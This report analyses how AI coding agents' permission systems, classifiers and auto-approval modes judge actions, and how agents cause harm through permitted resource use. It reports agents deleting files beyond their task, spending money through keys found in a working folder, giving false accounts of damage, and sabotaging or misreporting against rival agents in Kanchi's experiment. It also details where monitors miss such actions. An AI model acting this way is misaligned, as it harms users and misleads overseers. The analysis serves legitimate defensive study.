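# Harm from permitted actions and resource-aware limits on AI agents

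## How AI agents act and how their actions are approved

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and issuing actions in a loop, with little or no human input between them. The model only produces text, and the software around it turns some of that text into actions, such as running a command, editing a file, querying a database or renting a server. Each of these actions is a tool call. Before a tool call runs, software called a permission system allows it, blocks it or refers it to a human. Most permission systems sort actions by kind, which works well for dangers such as deleted files and leaked passwords. But an agent can also do damage with acceptable kinds of action if they use too many resources. For example, it can run up a large bill overnight or keep a database so busy that nobody else in the company can use it.

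### One task, step by step

Suppose someone at an online shop asks a coding agent why the sales report for September looks too low. Most agents handle such a request in much the same way, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the process for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. First the software assembles a prompt from the user's request, the developers' instructions, a list of the tools the model may call and a note of the agent's working folder. The model then generates either a final answer or a request for a tool call.

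For example, the model might first request a list of the files in the folder. The permission system allows the request, the software runs the command and adds the output to the end of the prompt, and the model runs again on the longer prompt. In the second round, the model requests to open the script that produces the report. In the third, it queries the shop's database to add up September's orders, and in the fourth, it corrects a date in the script. The loop stops when the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call.

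Four rounds is a short task, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back. The permission system has to decide before a tool runs, based on the text of the request. The query's result, running time and memory use are known only afterwards. In Codex, a request to run a command can include a time limit, but the limit is optional and the model sets it.

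### Allow, block, ask a human, ask a classifier

A permission system can allow a tool call, block it, show it to a human and wait for a decision, or pass it to a classifier, which here means a second model that judges whether the call should run.

In Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, users can write rules for the first three. The software checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A broad deny rule therefore overrides a narrower allow rule. For example, a user who denies every command of Amazon's cloud tool also denies the one that only lists stored files, even if an allow rule permits it. Because the software enforces the rules, an instruction in the prompt can change what the model attempts but not what the software allows. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) presents a similar sequence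 as a general pattern, in which a human decides on anything that no rule denies or allows.

Most calls never get that far. Claude Code treats a built-in set of commands as read-only, including those for listing a folder, printing a file and searching text, and normally runs them without asking. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), a framework for controlling what agents may access, defines reading as any operation that makes something visible to the agent without modifying the store it comes from, and explicitly includes queries. By that definition, three of the four calls in the sales-report example are reads. The only write is the correction to the script, which uses almost none of the computer's resources.

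Until recently, a human usually decided whether to allow a call that no rule settled. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 asked the user to approve individual actions while the agent ran. It also reported that no product relied on a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. That was soon out of date. OpenAI released a reviewing agent for Codex the same month, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August a classifier would approve actions in place of the user on most subscription plans.

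The main reason for the change is that people stop reading the prompts; Claude Code's users approve 97% of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the actions were approved automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a user who approves a one-line request to run a setup script also authorises whatever code the script contains. Users also write rules to avoid being asked. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with the word "python", which comes close to allowing everything. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users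 of Claude Code have every action approved automatically in about 20% of their sessions, and the share rises with experience.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that people adjust how closely they review an agent's actions according to their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, the time they have and the consequences of the action, so light review is not always careless. The paper warns designers against treating repeated approval as a settled preference, since it may only reflect fatigue. Much of an agent's appeal is that it can do long jobs in the background, which it cannot do if it stops every few minutes for approval.

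Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions with a model as the reviewer. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, an area with restricted access to folders and the network, and ran without review. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Codex continued by a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. In manual mode, all 720 actions would have interrupted a user.

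Humans remain the fallback when automated review repeatedly blocks an agent's actions. Claude Code resumes asking the user for approval after its classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Codex ends the agent's turn after three consecutive denials, or after ten in the last fifty reviews, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

The 9,280 unreviewed actions deserve as much attention as the seven denied ones. They ran without review because they stayed within the limits on file and network access, but a command can stay within both limits and still keep every processor in the machine busy for an hour.

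### What an action consumes

A resource, in the sense that matters for such a command, is anything finite that an action uses up or occupies. (Sharma and Grossman use the word differently, for the things an agent may have access to, such as a file or a month of a calendar.)

Some resources, such as money and tokens, are gone once an agent has used them. Tokens are the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and providers commonly bill by them. An agent's token use can grow much faster than its number of steps, even though no single tool call may look expensive, because each round sends the whole conversation so far back to the model. If every round adds 1,000 tokens, ten rounds send 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 10,000 = 55,000 tokens in total, and a hundred rounds send 5,050,000, about 92 times as many. Bolin confirms that the amount of data Codex sends grows quadratically. The computation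 grows more slowly because the provider can reuse its earlier work on the unchanged part of the prompt, but changing the list of tools halfway through is enough to prevent this reuse.

Other resources, such as processor time, memory, database connections and locks, become available again when the action ends. A connection is an open line between a program and a database, and a database accepts only a limited number at once. A lock is a hold on a table or row that makes certain other users wait until the holder has finished. Tying up these resources mostly wastes other people's time, so the damage, unlike a $500 server bill, depends on who else needs them at that moment. The same query, taking up half of a database's capacity for twenty minutes, may bother nobody at three in the morning but stall the shop's checkout at noon.

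The third call in the example was a database query, a request that describes the data someone wants, usually in a language called SQL. The database software determines how to find the data, so the wording of a query may not show how much work it requires. Suppose the shop has a table of 200 million orders. A query for one order by its number can use an index, a sorted lookup structure, and reads only a handful of entries. A query for the average order per customer since the shop opened may have to read all 200 million rows, holding partial results in memory and keeping processors and disks busy throughout.

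Queries that combine tables can be far worse. If the agent leaves out the condition that links two tables of 100,000 rows each, the database pairs every row of one with every row of the other and produces 10 billion rows. All three queries are read-only, so a rule that allows reads allows all of them. In many databases, even a read holds a light lock that prevents administrators from changing the table's structure until the read finishes.

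### Two ways for a check to be wrong

Blocking only the heavy queries requires judging each query before it runs, and some of those judgments will be wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines the false negative rate as the fraction of dangerous actions that a check lets through, and the false positive rate as the fraction of harmless actions that it blocks.

A hypothetical agent issues 1,000 actions, 20 of which would do damage. A check blocks 15 of the 20, so its false negative rate is 5/20, or 25%. It also blocks 49 of the 980 harmless actions, a false positive rate of 5%. These rates are easy to misread because they have different denominators. Although the false positive rate is only 5%, fewer than a quarter of the 64 blocked actions would have done damage. Overall accuracy can also mislead, because a check that blocked nothing would classify 980 of the 1,000 actions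 correctly while missing all 20 damaging ones.

Damage from resource consumption comes in degrees. A predictor estimates how much an action will consume, for example in seconds or dollars, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the software blocks the action. Lowering the threshold stops more damaging actions but also more harmless ones. Comparing two predictors at a single threshold can therefore mislead, because one may simply have the stricter setting.

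Both rates also depend on what the testers counted as dangerous. Anthropic measured a false negative rate of 17% for its classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped what its user wanted. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, pointed out that the classifier let through 11% of dangerous commands in a later test, but agreed that auto mode was better than constant prompts. The dangers Anthropic describes are mostly things like deleted branches, exposed credentials and unauthorised changes to shared systems, so neither figure is evidence of how the classifier handles a query that stalls a database without changing anything.

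### Two candidate predictors

A permission system that sorts actions by type may not catch harm by consumption. If it can't, one of two numbers computed before the action might predict the damage better. The first is the cost estimate that databases compute before running a query, which predicts the time or resources the query will use. Some systems use it for admission control, which means deciding whether to run a request now, queue it or refuse it. The second is an impact measure, which comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. It puts a number on how much an agent's action changes the world, and that number serves as a penalty on the agent. The two measures can give opposite results. A query that reads 200 million rows and alters none has a high cost estimate, but it would score close to zero on an impact measure that looks only at lasting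 changes to the data. Deleting the only copy of a small file uses almost no computing resources, but the loss is permanent.

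## Harm caused without breaking a permission

A query that reads 200 million rows can stall an online shop's checkout even when the permission system has applied its rules correctly. Harm of this kind has four features. The platform permits the action. The agent uses credentials that its user supplied or left accessible, so it has not stolen them. The action breaks no rule that software enforces. Finally, someone loses money, time or data that they would not otherwise have lost. An agent that spends $40 on a server its user would have rented anyway has therefore caused no loss.

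Unauthorized use of an account can lead to a similar bill. Jesse Davies, an Australian AI consultant, woke up to a Google Cloud bill of about $18,400 on an account with a budget of about $7, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget*. An attacker had sent more than 60,000 requests with an API key left in a published project. An API key is a string of characters that lets a program charge its use of a service to someone's account. This case falls outside the definition because the attacker had no right to use the key.

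### Permission, assignment and harm

*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) distinguishes an agent's permissions from its assignments. An agent has permission for an action if the platform will not stop it, and an assignment if someone gave it the work. Software enforces permissions, while assignments rest on convention and review. The two rarely match, because companies grant permissions by role and seldom change them, whereas assignments can change every hour. For example, an agent may be able to cancel any job in a project although its current task concerns only one.

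Whether an action does harm is a separate matter again. Suppose the shop's agent has permission to read and change everything in the sales system, and its assignment is to correct the September report. The permission system allows all four of these actions:

| Action | Part of the assignment? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects a date in the report's script | Yes | No |
| Corrects a spelling mistake in a colleague's script | No | No |
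| Cancels a colleague's overnight job to free a database connection | No | Yes |
| Runs the report's query at noon and stalls the checkout | Yes | Yes |

Software with access to the assignments could stop the agent from cancelling the colleague's job, but the assignments would provide no reason to stop the noon query, since the user asked for that report.

### Money

The best-documented bill is that of dev112, a user of OpenAI's developer forum, who describes it in *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (2026). In July 2026, dev112 split a large image and video analysis job among ten Codex sessions on a fixed-price subscription, each with instructions to keep working until its batch was complete. The instructions banned the ChatGPT website but did not mention OpenAI's metered service, which charges by the token. The working folder contained the configuration file for dev112's own application,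 which included keys for OpenAI's and Google's paid services.

One session wrote Python scripts that read the keys and sent the work to both companies. On July 19, usage on the OpenAI key alone came to 1,917 requests and 62.2 million tokens, and cost about $453. The month's OpenAI bill was $812.47, although dev112 had set a spending limit of $600. Google also charged for its share, but dev112 could not separate those charges from the charges for the application's normal traffic. Some of the money presumably bought analysis that dev112 wanted, so the loss may be smaller than the bill.

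According to dev112, the session turned to the paid services after it used up its subscription quota. In the transcript lines quoted in the post, however, the quota message appears at the end, after the scripts, so the order of events is uncertain. The charges are not in doubt, because they come from the billing export.

The post does not give the session's permission settings. Codex itself only ran some Python scripts, and a rule allowing every command that begins with "python", like one that some users inside OpenAI had, would have allowed them. The paid calls did not appear in Codex's request log because the scripts made them directly. Denying access to the network or the key file would have prevented the whole bill, so access rules can stop some runaway spending. However, they do so by blocking every paid request, and if a task requires paid requests, a rule that allows them does not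 limit whether the agent makes one or 1,917.

In a case from May 2026, the agent had a type-based rule, but it covered the wrong action. The agent applied to join DN42, a network on which hobbyists practise the techniques used to run the internet's backbone, so that it could index the network. Amazon Web Services, which rents out servers, billed its operator $6,531.30. Lan Tian (2026) describes the case from the network participants' side in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*. The operator had given the agent a key to the Amazon account, so no theft occurred.

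The agent told the participants that its instructions prevented it from writing code in git repositories, the shared stores where programmers keep their files, so it asked a volunteer to file its registration, which costs almost nothing. The bill came from renting servers, which the rule did not cover. The rule was also only an instruction in the agent's prompt, and the agent later submitted a pull request, which is a proposed change to a repository.

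Lan Tian is not the operator, so the size of the bill is second-hand, which weakens the case as evidence. Some participants also deliberately misled the agent and tried to make it waste paid traffic, which may have increased the bill. The operator shut the agent down after about 24 hours.

The case does show that an action's type is a poor guide to its size. A scan tries the network addresses in a range one after another, so two commands that differ by a few characters could require vastly different amounts of work. At a billion addresses a second, scanning a range of 256 addresses would take far less than a second. Scanning fd00::/8, a range that came up in the DN42 discussion, would take more than 40 billion billion years because it contains 2^120 addresses.

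On a fixed-price subscription, runaway use uses up the user's quota instead of adding to the bill. *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* (2026), by the software company Relux Works, analyses the company's archive of 3,808 Codex sessions. The 52 sessions that used goal mode, which restarts the model 0.03 seconds after each turn, consumed half of all the input tokens. The average goal-mode session used about 72 times as much input as the average for other sessions. The main cause was that the agent kept checking whether long jobs had finished, and each check sent hundreds of thousands of tokens of earlier conversation back to the model. Checking on a job is normally a read operation, so a rule that allows reads would allow every check.

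A background feature can use up quota in the same way without any request from the user. In *Codex Chronicle generated 572 background summaries overnight and consumed quota*, a user reports that Chronicle, which saves summaries as a memory for Codex, wrote 572 of them between midnight and 11:40 a.m., or one every 73 seconds. The user considers this a bug and inferred the effect on the quota. No permission was at issue, because the user had enabled Chronicle.

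### Lasting loss

Rules about the type of action are better suited to deletion, if someone has switched them on. In July 2026, Willison (2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. The model had tried to change the setting for the user's home directory to point to a temporary folder, and then deleted the real home directory by mistake. This happened most often when users had given Codex full access without the sandbox or automatic review running. A rule requiring the user's approval before every deletion would at least have interrupted the command.

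In other accounts, the permission settings are unclear. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, lasertiger reports that Codex, asked only to reboot a server, destroyed the software that starts the server's programs and the containers they ran in. The user puts the cost at more than $10,000. If the account is right, the agent had permission to do far more than its task required.

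*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* has the largest collection of such cases. Of its 290 public reports, 207 involve actual or demonstrated harm to files. These include 158 incidents with confirmed harm and 49 attacks that someone showed to be possible. Overwriting was the most common kind of damage, at 44%, followed by deletion at 39% and leaked secrets at 17%. In 42% of the cases, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on.

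Where the outcome is known, the data could not be recovered at all in 23% of cases and only partly in 17%. Another 29% took the user substantial effort to repair, for instance from backups, and 31% were easy to reverse. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where this is known. Where the agent's reaction is known, in 68% of cases it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 11% it gave a false account of what had happened.

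Many of these cases fit the definition of permitted harm. One agent had instructions to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all of the project's code. Another tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory, because the command line treats that character as shorthand for the directory. The definition does not fit the 77 of the 290 reports in which an agent could get round the rules on its built-in tools by running an ordinary command, or the 21 that involve hidden instructions from an attacker. People are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a file they restored in a minute, so the 40% of publicly reported cases with permanent loss probably overstates how often an agent's mistakes are permanent.

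The same researchers built YoloFS, a filesystem that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In 8 of them the agent noticed the damage and undid it, and in the other 3 the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. This works because a deletion can wait for approval, but rejecting a command's changes doesn't recover the processor time and money it used while running. In that respect, harm from using up resources is harder to reverse than the loss of a file with a good backup.

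### Delay

Delay is the hardest of the three kinds of damage to document. A large bill shows a date and an account number, and a missing file is easy to notice, but a customer whose page loads slowly rarely learns whose query caused it. The agent's user may not notice either. Kanchi points out that the log records such a step as the agent's own approved action and doesn't link it to a colleague's missed deadline. Even on one person's computer, a file search, which only reads data, can go so far outside the project and use so much memory that other programs stop responding.

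Kanchi's experiment measures delay directly, as missed deadlines. In each run, two agents based on the same model shared a simulated workplace. Each had a written record of which resources it was responsible for, but the platform also let it act on the other's resources. Kanchi calls it a violation when an agent changes one of the other agent's resources. The rest of this section uses the term "crossing" instead.

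A fixed program, rather than a model, detected the crossings from the logs. It counted an action as a crossing if the platform permitted it, the written record assigned the resource to the other agent, and the action changed that resource. It would therefore not count an action that only slowed the other agent down, such as a heavy query that changed nothing.

One of the two workplaces was a release pipeline, the series of automated jobs that tests and packages software before publication. Each agent had to finish its own pipeline by round 12, and both drew on a shared pool of machines. With the best legal play, an agent could finish by round 9 or 10. Kanchi set each agent's reward with the formula

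R_i = (1 − λ)S_i + λ(50 + (S_i − S_j)/2),

where S_i is the agent's own score, S_j is the other agent's score and λ sets how competitive the reward is. At λ = 0, an agent earns its own score. At λ = 1, only the difference counts. An agent that fails with a score of 0 while the other succeeds with 100 then earns 50 + (0 − 100)/2 = 0. If it cancels the other agent's job and both score 0, it earns 50. Sabotage therefore pays, even though it does nothing for the agent's own release.

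Kanchi varied three conditions separately: whether the reward was competitive, whether the prompt listed actions against the other agent's pipeline, and whether it stated what those actions would achieve. Each of three models played 52 episodes under each combination. When the prompt did not list the actions, no model acted against the other agent's pipeline in any episode, although the tool was always available. With a competitive reward and the actions listed, GLM-5 did so in 6 episodes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 20 and DeepSeek V3.2 in 3. When the prompt also stated what the actions would achieve, the numbers rose to 18, 52 and 48 respectively. The agents' permissions were the same throughout, so permissions alone cannot explain the difference.

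The agents were under unusual pressure. The agent that started behind never completed its own release in any of 1,247 episodes, and the legal route to success appears only in Kanchi's simulation of ideal play. The results show what these models did when they were losing and could gain by hurting a rival, which makes the results a poor guide to how often agents interfere with each other in ordinary work.

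The other workplace was a queue of security incidents. Each of the two agents had to resolve one incident before a deadline, and both needed the same slot to do it. The slot went to the incident with the higher severity rating, even if the other agent was already using it. An agent could delay its rival by lowering the rating of the rival's incident or removing that incident from the queue, both of which are crossings. It could also rate its own incident as more severe than the facts warranted.

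Six models showed a similar pattern in an early trial in this setting, with ten episodes per condition. When the prompt did not list the action, GLM-5 crossed once and the other models never did. When the prompt listed the action and stated its effect, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each crossed in nine of ten episodes, and DeepSeek V3.2 crossed in all ten. GPT-6 Astra never crossed, but it returned no text on most calls, so this result is not evidence of restraint.

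Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, did not cross in any of 100 episodes in the two workplaces. They mostly explained their refusals by citing harm or unfairness to the other agent, and only about 28% of the refusals mentioned whose resource it was. Kanchi warns that Opus 5.5 may have recognised the situation as a test.

Kanchi then changed the incident queue so that both agents could always finish on time, and tried two defences in it. One was a fixed rule that refused any action on a resource not assigned to the agent. The other was a judge, a smaller model that saw the proposed action and the list of assignments and then allowed or denied it. The table gives the number of episodes, out of 40, in which an agent crossed and the number in which the other agent missed its deadline.

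| Defence | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 crossed, 0 missed | 27 crossed, 15 missed | 24 crossed, 14 missed |
| Fixed rule | none | none | none |
| Judge | none | 0 crossed, 1 missed | none |

The fixed rule was bound to stop every crossing, because it refused exactly the actions that the detector counted. The fall in missed deadlines is more informative, since agents blocked from one kind of interference could have turned to another, and they hardly did. With the fixed rule, both agents finished on time in all 40 episodes for every model, up from 16 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 21 for DeepSeek V3.2. The judge did nearly as well, and by Kanchi's main definition it blocked no legitimate action. Its median decision time was 0.82 seconds. In this setting, therefore, checks that used the assignments prevented almost all the delay. A rule based only on the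 type of action could not have done this, because changing a severity rating is the same type of action whoever the incident belongs to.

Neither defence stopped an agent from exaggerating the severity of its own incident. This happened in five defended episodes, and in one the other agent missed its deadline as a result. The judge allowed the exaggeration because the action named only the agent's own incident. In a separate demonstration, the judge blocked an action because it named the other agent's incident, even though the action would have helped that agent. Kanchi concludes that a defence should also consider what an action will do and check the information that agents report about themselves.

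The one missed deadline shows that an action can be permitted, fall within an agent's own assignment and still harm someone else. The harm came from a false report, which could have been caught by comparing the severity rating with the facts of the incident, without predicting the agent's resource use. The release pipeline came closer to testing resource use, because its agents shared a limited pool of machines. But Kanchi designed the simulation so that an agent could harm its rival only by acting on the rival's pipeline, which ruled out harm from using too many machines.

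## Sorting actions by type: what the check sees and misses

Kanchi's fixed rule worked because someone had written down which agent each resource belonged to. Most permission systems have no such list and sort actions by type instead. Three widely used schemes are the web's category of safe requests, the hints that describe tools to agents, and the tiers of Claude Code's auto mode. All three separate actions that change something from actions that don't, but none measures how much of a resource an action uses.

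### Safe requests on the web

Programs on the web send requests to servers through HTTP, and each request has a method, such as GET to fetch a page or DELETE to remove something. Under the current standard, RFC 9110, a method is safe if it is essentially read-only, meaning that the client neither requests nor expects any change to the server's state. GET is the most familiar safe method.

Under the standard, reasonable use of a safe method should not cause harm, loss of property or an "unusual burden" on the server. But this expectation is about how people will use safe methods and does not determine whether a particular request is safe. A GET request that makes a server read 200 million rows may be unreasonable, but it has the same label as any other GET request.

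Two examples in RFC 9110 show the limits of the "safe" label. Most servers log every request, and a request still counts as safe if the log fills the disk and the server fails. Clicking on an advertisement also counts as safe, although it often charges the advertiser's account. The client isn't responsible for either effect because it didn't ask for them. That reasoning suits the label's original purpose of letting search engines and browsers fetch pages automatically without changing anything by accident. It suits agents less well, because an agent can compose much heavier requests than a program that only follows links.

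*The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) defines a new safe method that carries a whole query in the body of the request. A GET query has to fit into the web address, which limits its length, and QUERY removes that limit. One of the standard's examples lists SQL among the formats a server might accept. A permission system that allows every safe method would therefore allow any read-only SQL query sent this way, however much computing power it uses.

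*The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025), an earlier draft from the IETF, the body that sets internet standards, included a reminder that a server may have to allocate "computing and memory resources" to a QUERY request. The corresponding paragraph of the final version omits this. The final version's security section adds notes on logging, caching and requests between websites, but nothing on how many resources a query may consume.

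QUERY is also idempotent, meaning that repeating a request has the same intended effect as making it once. Software may therefore resend a query automatically after a connection fails. Resending doesn't harm the stored data, but it can add to the load. If the connection failed because a heavy query had overloaded the database, the server may still be working on the first copy when the second arrives.

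### Four hints about a tool

The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting agents to tools, such as a calendar or a company's database. Since March 2025, it has let the server that provides a tool describe the tool with four yes-or-no hints.

| Hint | Question | Answer if the server gives none | What the agent's software may do if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No | Skip the confirmation |
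| Destructive | Can its changes destroy something, as opposed to only adding? | Yes | Warn the user |
| Idempotent | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No | Retry after a failure |
| Open-world | Does it deal with outside systems? | Yes | Treat the output with suspicion |

The defaults are cautious, and the agent's software is supposed to treat hints as unreliable unless they come from a trusted server, but neither precaution helps with overconsumption. Suppose the online shop runs its own server with a tool that executes any read-only SQL query. The tool's read-only hint is true and comes from a trusted server, so the agent's software may skip the confirmation. The hint describes the tool rather than each call, so it is the same whether a query reads three rows or 200 million.

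By March 2026, developers had proposed five additions. Their titles refer to trust and sensitivity, unsafe output, secrets, trusted tools, and "comprehensive" annotations for governance and user experience. None mentions cost, time or load, although the last is broad enough to include them.

The protocol's maintainers have drafted questions for judging such proposals. One is what the agent's software would do differently if it had the hint. For a cost hint, there is a good answer, because the software could ask the user about any call above a cost threshold. Another question is whether the hint has to be true to be useful. A cost hint would have to be, and the maintainers think guarantees of this kind belong in the software that authorises or runs the tool.

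A company that controls both the server and the agent could already attach its own cost field to a tool, but other companies' agents would ignore it. A working group is considering whether software should compute some annotations at runtime instead of having the server declare them in advance. A useful cost hint would have to be computed at runtime, because a query tool's cost varies from call to call.

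### Auto mode's three tiers

According to Anthropic's March 2026 announcement, Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. The first covers tools that cannot modify state, such as those for reading files and searching text, and anything the user's own rules allow. (Auto mode suspends rules that would permit any code to run, such as one that allows every "python" command.) The second covers edits inside the project's folder, which the user can review and undo afterwards. Actions in these two tiers run without further review.

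Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. Its first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is biased towards blocking. If it blocks an action, a second stage checks the action again with step-by-step reasoning. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. Adding the second stage cut this to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

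The classifier began with more than twenty block rules in four groups:

- destroying data or sending it outside the company
- weakening security, for example by turning off logging
- acting on things the agent has no reason to trust, such as code from unknown sources
- bypassing review or affecting other people, for example by changing jobs the agent did not create

By November 2026, Anthropic's documentation listed more than forty kinds of action that the classifier blocks by default. None is defined by money, computing time or load. Some involve a rough count of the things an action destroys or alters, as with mass deletion of cloud storage, or a command that applies to everything on a shared cluster and so affects other users' jobs. These rules don't cover a query that alters nothing, however long it runs.

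*Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) quotes the default allow rule for read-only operations, which permits queries that don't modify state as long as the web address contains no sensitive information. The rule makes an exception if the agent is clearly using reads to prepare for a blocked action, but not if a query is heavy. The noon query that stalls the shop's checkout would therefore pass. If the agent ran it as a shell command, it would go to the classifier, which would allow it under this rule.

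Users can add their own rules in plain language, such as "block database queries likely to run for more than a minute". But according to Anthropic, allow rules override ordinary block rules, so the permission for read-only queries could cancel the new rule. To prevent that, the user would have to add it to a separate list of absolute blocks. Even then, the classifier would have to guess the running time from the wording of the query.

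### What the tests measured

The March test used the 52 real cases of overstepping as dangerous actions and 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees as ordinary ones. Auto mode missed about nine of the 52 and blocked about 40 of the 10,000. With only 52 dangerous cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%, even if those cases were a random sample.

Each of the 52 actions entered the sample because an employee refused it or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample favours visible harm. An employee is more likely to notice an attempt to delete a branch than a query that slows down a colleague's work. Anthropic does not report whether any of the 52 involved heavy use of resources. The 10,000 ordinary calls can't show how the check handles harmful resource use either, because the test appears to count all of them as harmless. If one of them slowed a database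 for an hour, allowing it would still count as correct.

In most of the cases Anthropic examined where the classifier let a dangerous action through, it had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" has not agreed to a force push, which overwrites a repository's history. Overconsumption is a different problem, because a user who asks for September's sales figures has agreed to the query but may have no idea how large it is.

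In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison with human reviewers. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks with Claude Code. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured.

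The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. The testers also grew less careful over a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users may be more careful. The gap is so wide that this probably doesn't change which of the two does better. But the 89% applies to commands whose text was clearly dangerous, whereas a heavy query often looks much like a light one.

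The third comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such analysis. A model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 meant a reversible change on the user's own machine, 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company. Actions that the user had not explicitly requested caused harm rated 7 or higher in 2.4% of the auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the manually approved ones.

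The groups were not randomly assigned, so differences between the users or their tasks may explain part of the gap. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, which are presumably much worse than average. A more basic problem with using the comparison as evidence about overconsumption is that it leaves out harm from actions the user explicitly requested. If a user tells the agent to run the sales report at noon and the query stalls the checkout, the comparison excludes that harm.

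In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude tried during a long session to kill processes across about two thousand pods, which are groups of programs that run together on a cluster. It had also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

The jobs' owners would have lost computing time and had to wait for new runs, so a check based mainly on action type can sometimes prevent a large waste of resources. It could do so here because the block rules cover commands that kill or delete things. If Claude had instead started two thousand pods and crowded out the training jobs, the delay could have been just as long, but no rule in the published list covers starting too many ordinary jobs.

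### From labels to amounts

Anthropic could add more rules, and a longer list might do better. But there is an argument that no list of this kind can solve the problem. It has three premises:

1. The check decides by an action's label, such as "read-only" or "delete".
2. Actions with the same label can differ in consumption by orders of magnitude.
3. Whether consumption does damage depends on the amount, on how busy the resource already is and on how much other actions have used.

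If all three are true, no list of allowed and denied labels can separate the harmful actions from the harmless ones. Looking up one order and scanning 200 million rows are both reads, so the list must either allow both or deny both.

Denying the whole type is sometimes the right choice anyway. Suppose an agent issues 1,000 reads, five of which would stall the checkout, and each of the other 995 is worth $5 to the shop. If a stall costs $500, allowing all the reads costs the shop $2,500, while denying them all costs it $4,975 in lost work. If a stall costs $2,000, allowing them all costs $10,000, so denying them is better. But a check that could pick out the five would prevent the damage and keep the useful work. Denial makes more sense for actions like renting servers, which few tasks require, than for reading, which an agent does constantly.

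Finer labels would reduce the variation among actions that share a label. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a particularly detailed scheme called PORTICO, which classifies each request by tool, required privilege, resource, kind of effect, purpose and current phase of the task. PORTICO is meant to withdraw permissions that an agent no longer needs. In one example, an agent gets access to a second source file when it needs to edit it and loses that access once the tests pass. PORTICO refused all ten attempts to reuse a permission after its withdrawal. A comparison system that granted the same permissions but never withdrew them allowed all ten.

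None of the six fields records an amount, so PORTICO would treat a lookup of one order and a scan of the whole table alike when the shop's agent investigates the September report. Both actions use the same tool and privilege on the same table, for the same purpose and in the same phase.

The shop could go further and replace free-form queries with a short menu of actions, such as "find an order by its number" or "add up one day's sales". Each action would have its own label and usually predictable resource use. This works well for routine tasks, but an agent investigating a wrong figure often needs a query that isn't on the menu. Resource use can also vary within one action, since "list a customer's orders" might return three rows for one customer and a million for another.

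A better objection is that a classifier doesn't have to rely on labels. The first premise holds for auto mode's first two tiers and for the rules users write, which, according to Anthropic, consist of a tool's name and an optional pattern. A rule that allows the command "npm test", for example, allows a project's tests whether they take a second or an hour. But the classifier reads the whole command, and its instructions are to judge the real effect. If an agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier judges what the script does. A capable model could spot a query that joins two large tables without a linking condition, or a scan of 2^120 network addresses. A rule to look for such things would probably catch some of the worst cases with little overhead.

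The text of a command omits relevant facts about the database, such as the size of a table, its indexes and the current load. Because the classifier doesn't receive the tools' output, it may lack these facts even after the agent has looked them up. A classifier given only the text has no basis for treating a query differently when the database is busy than when it is quiet.

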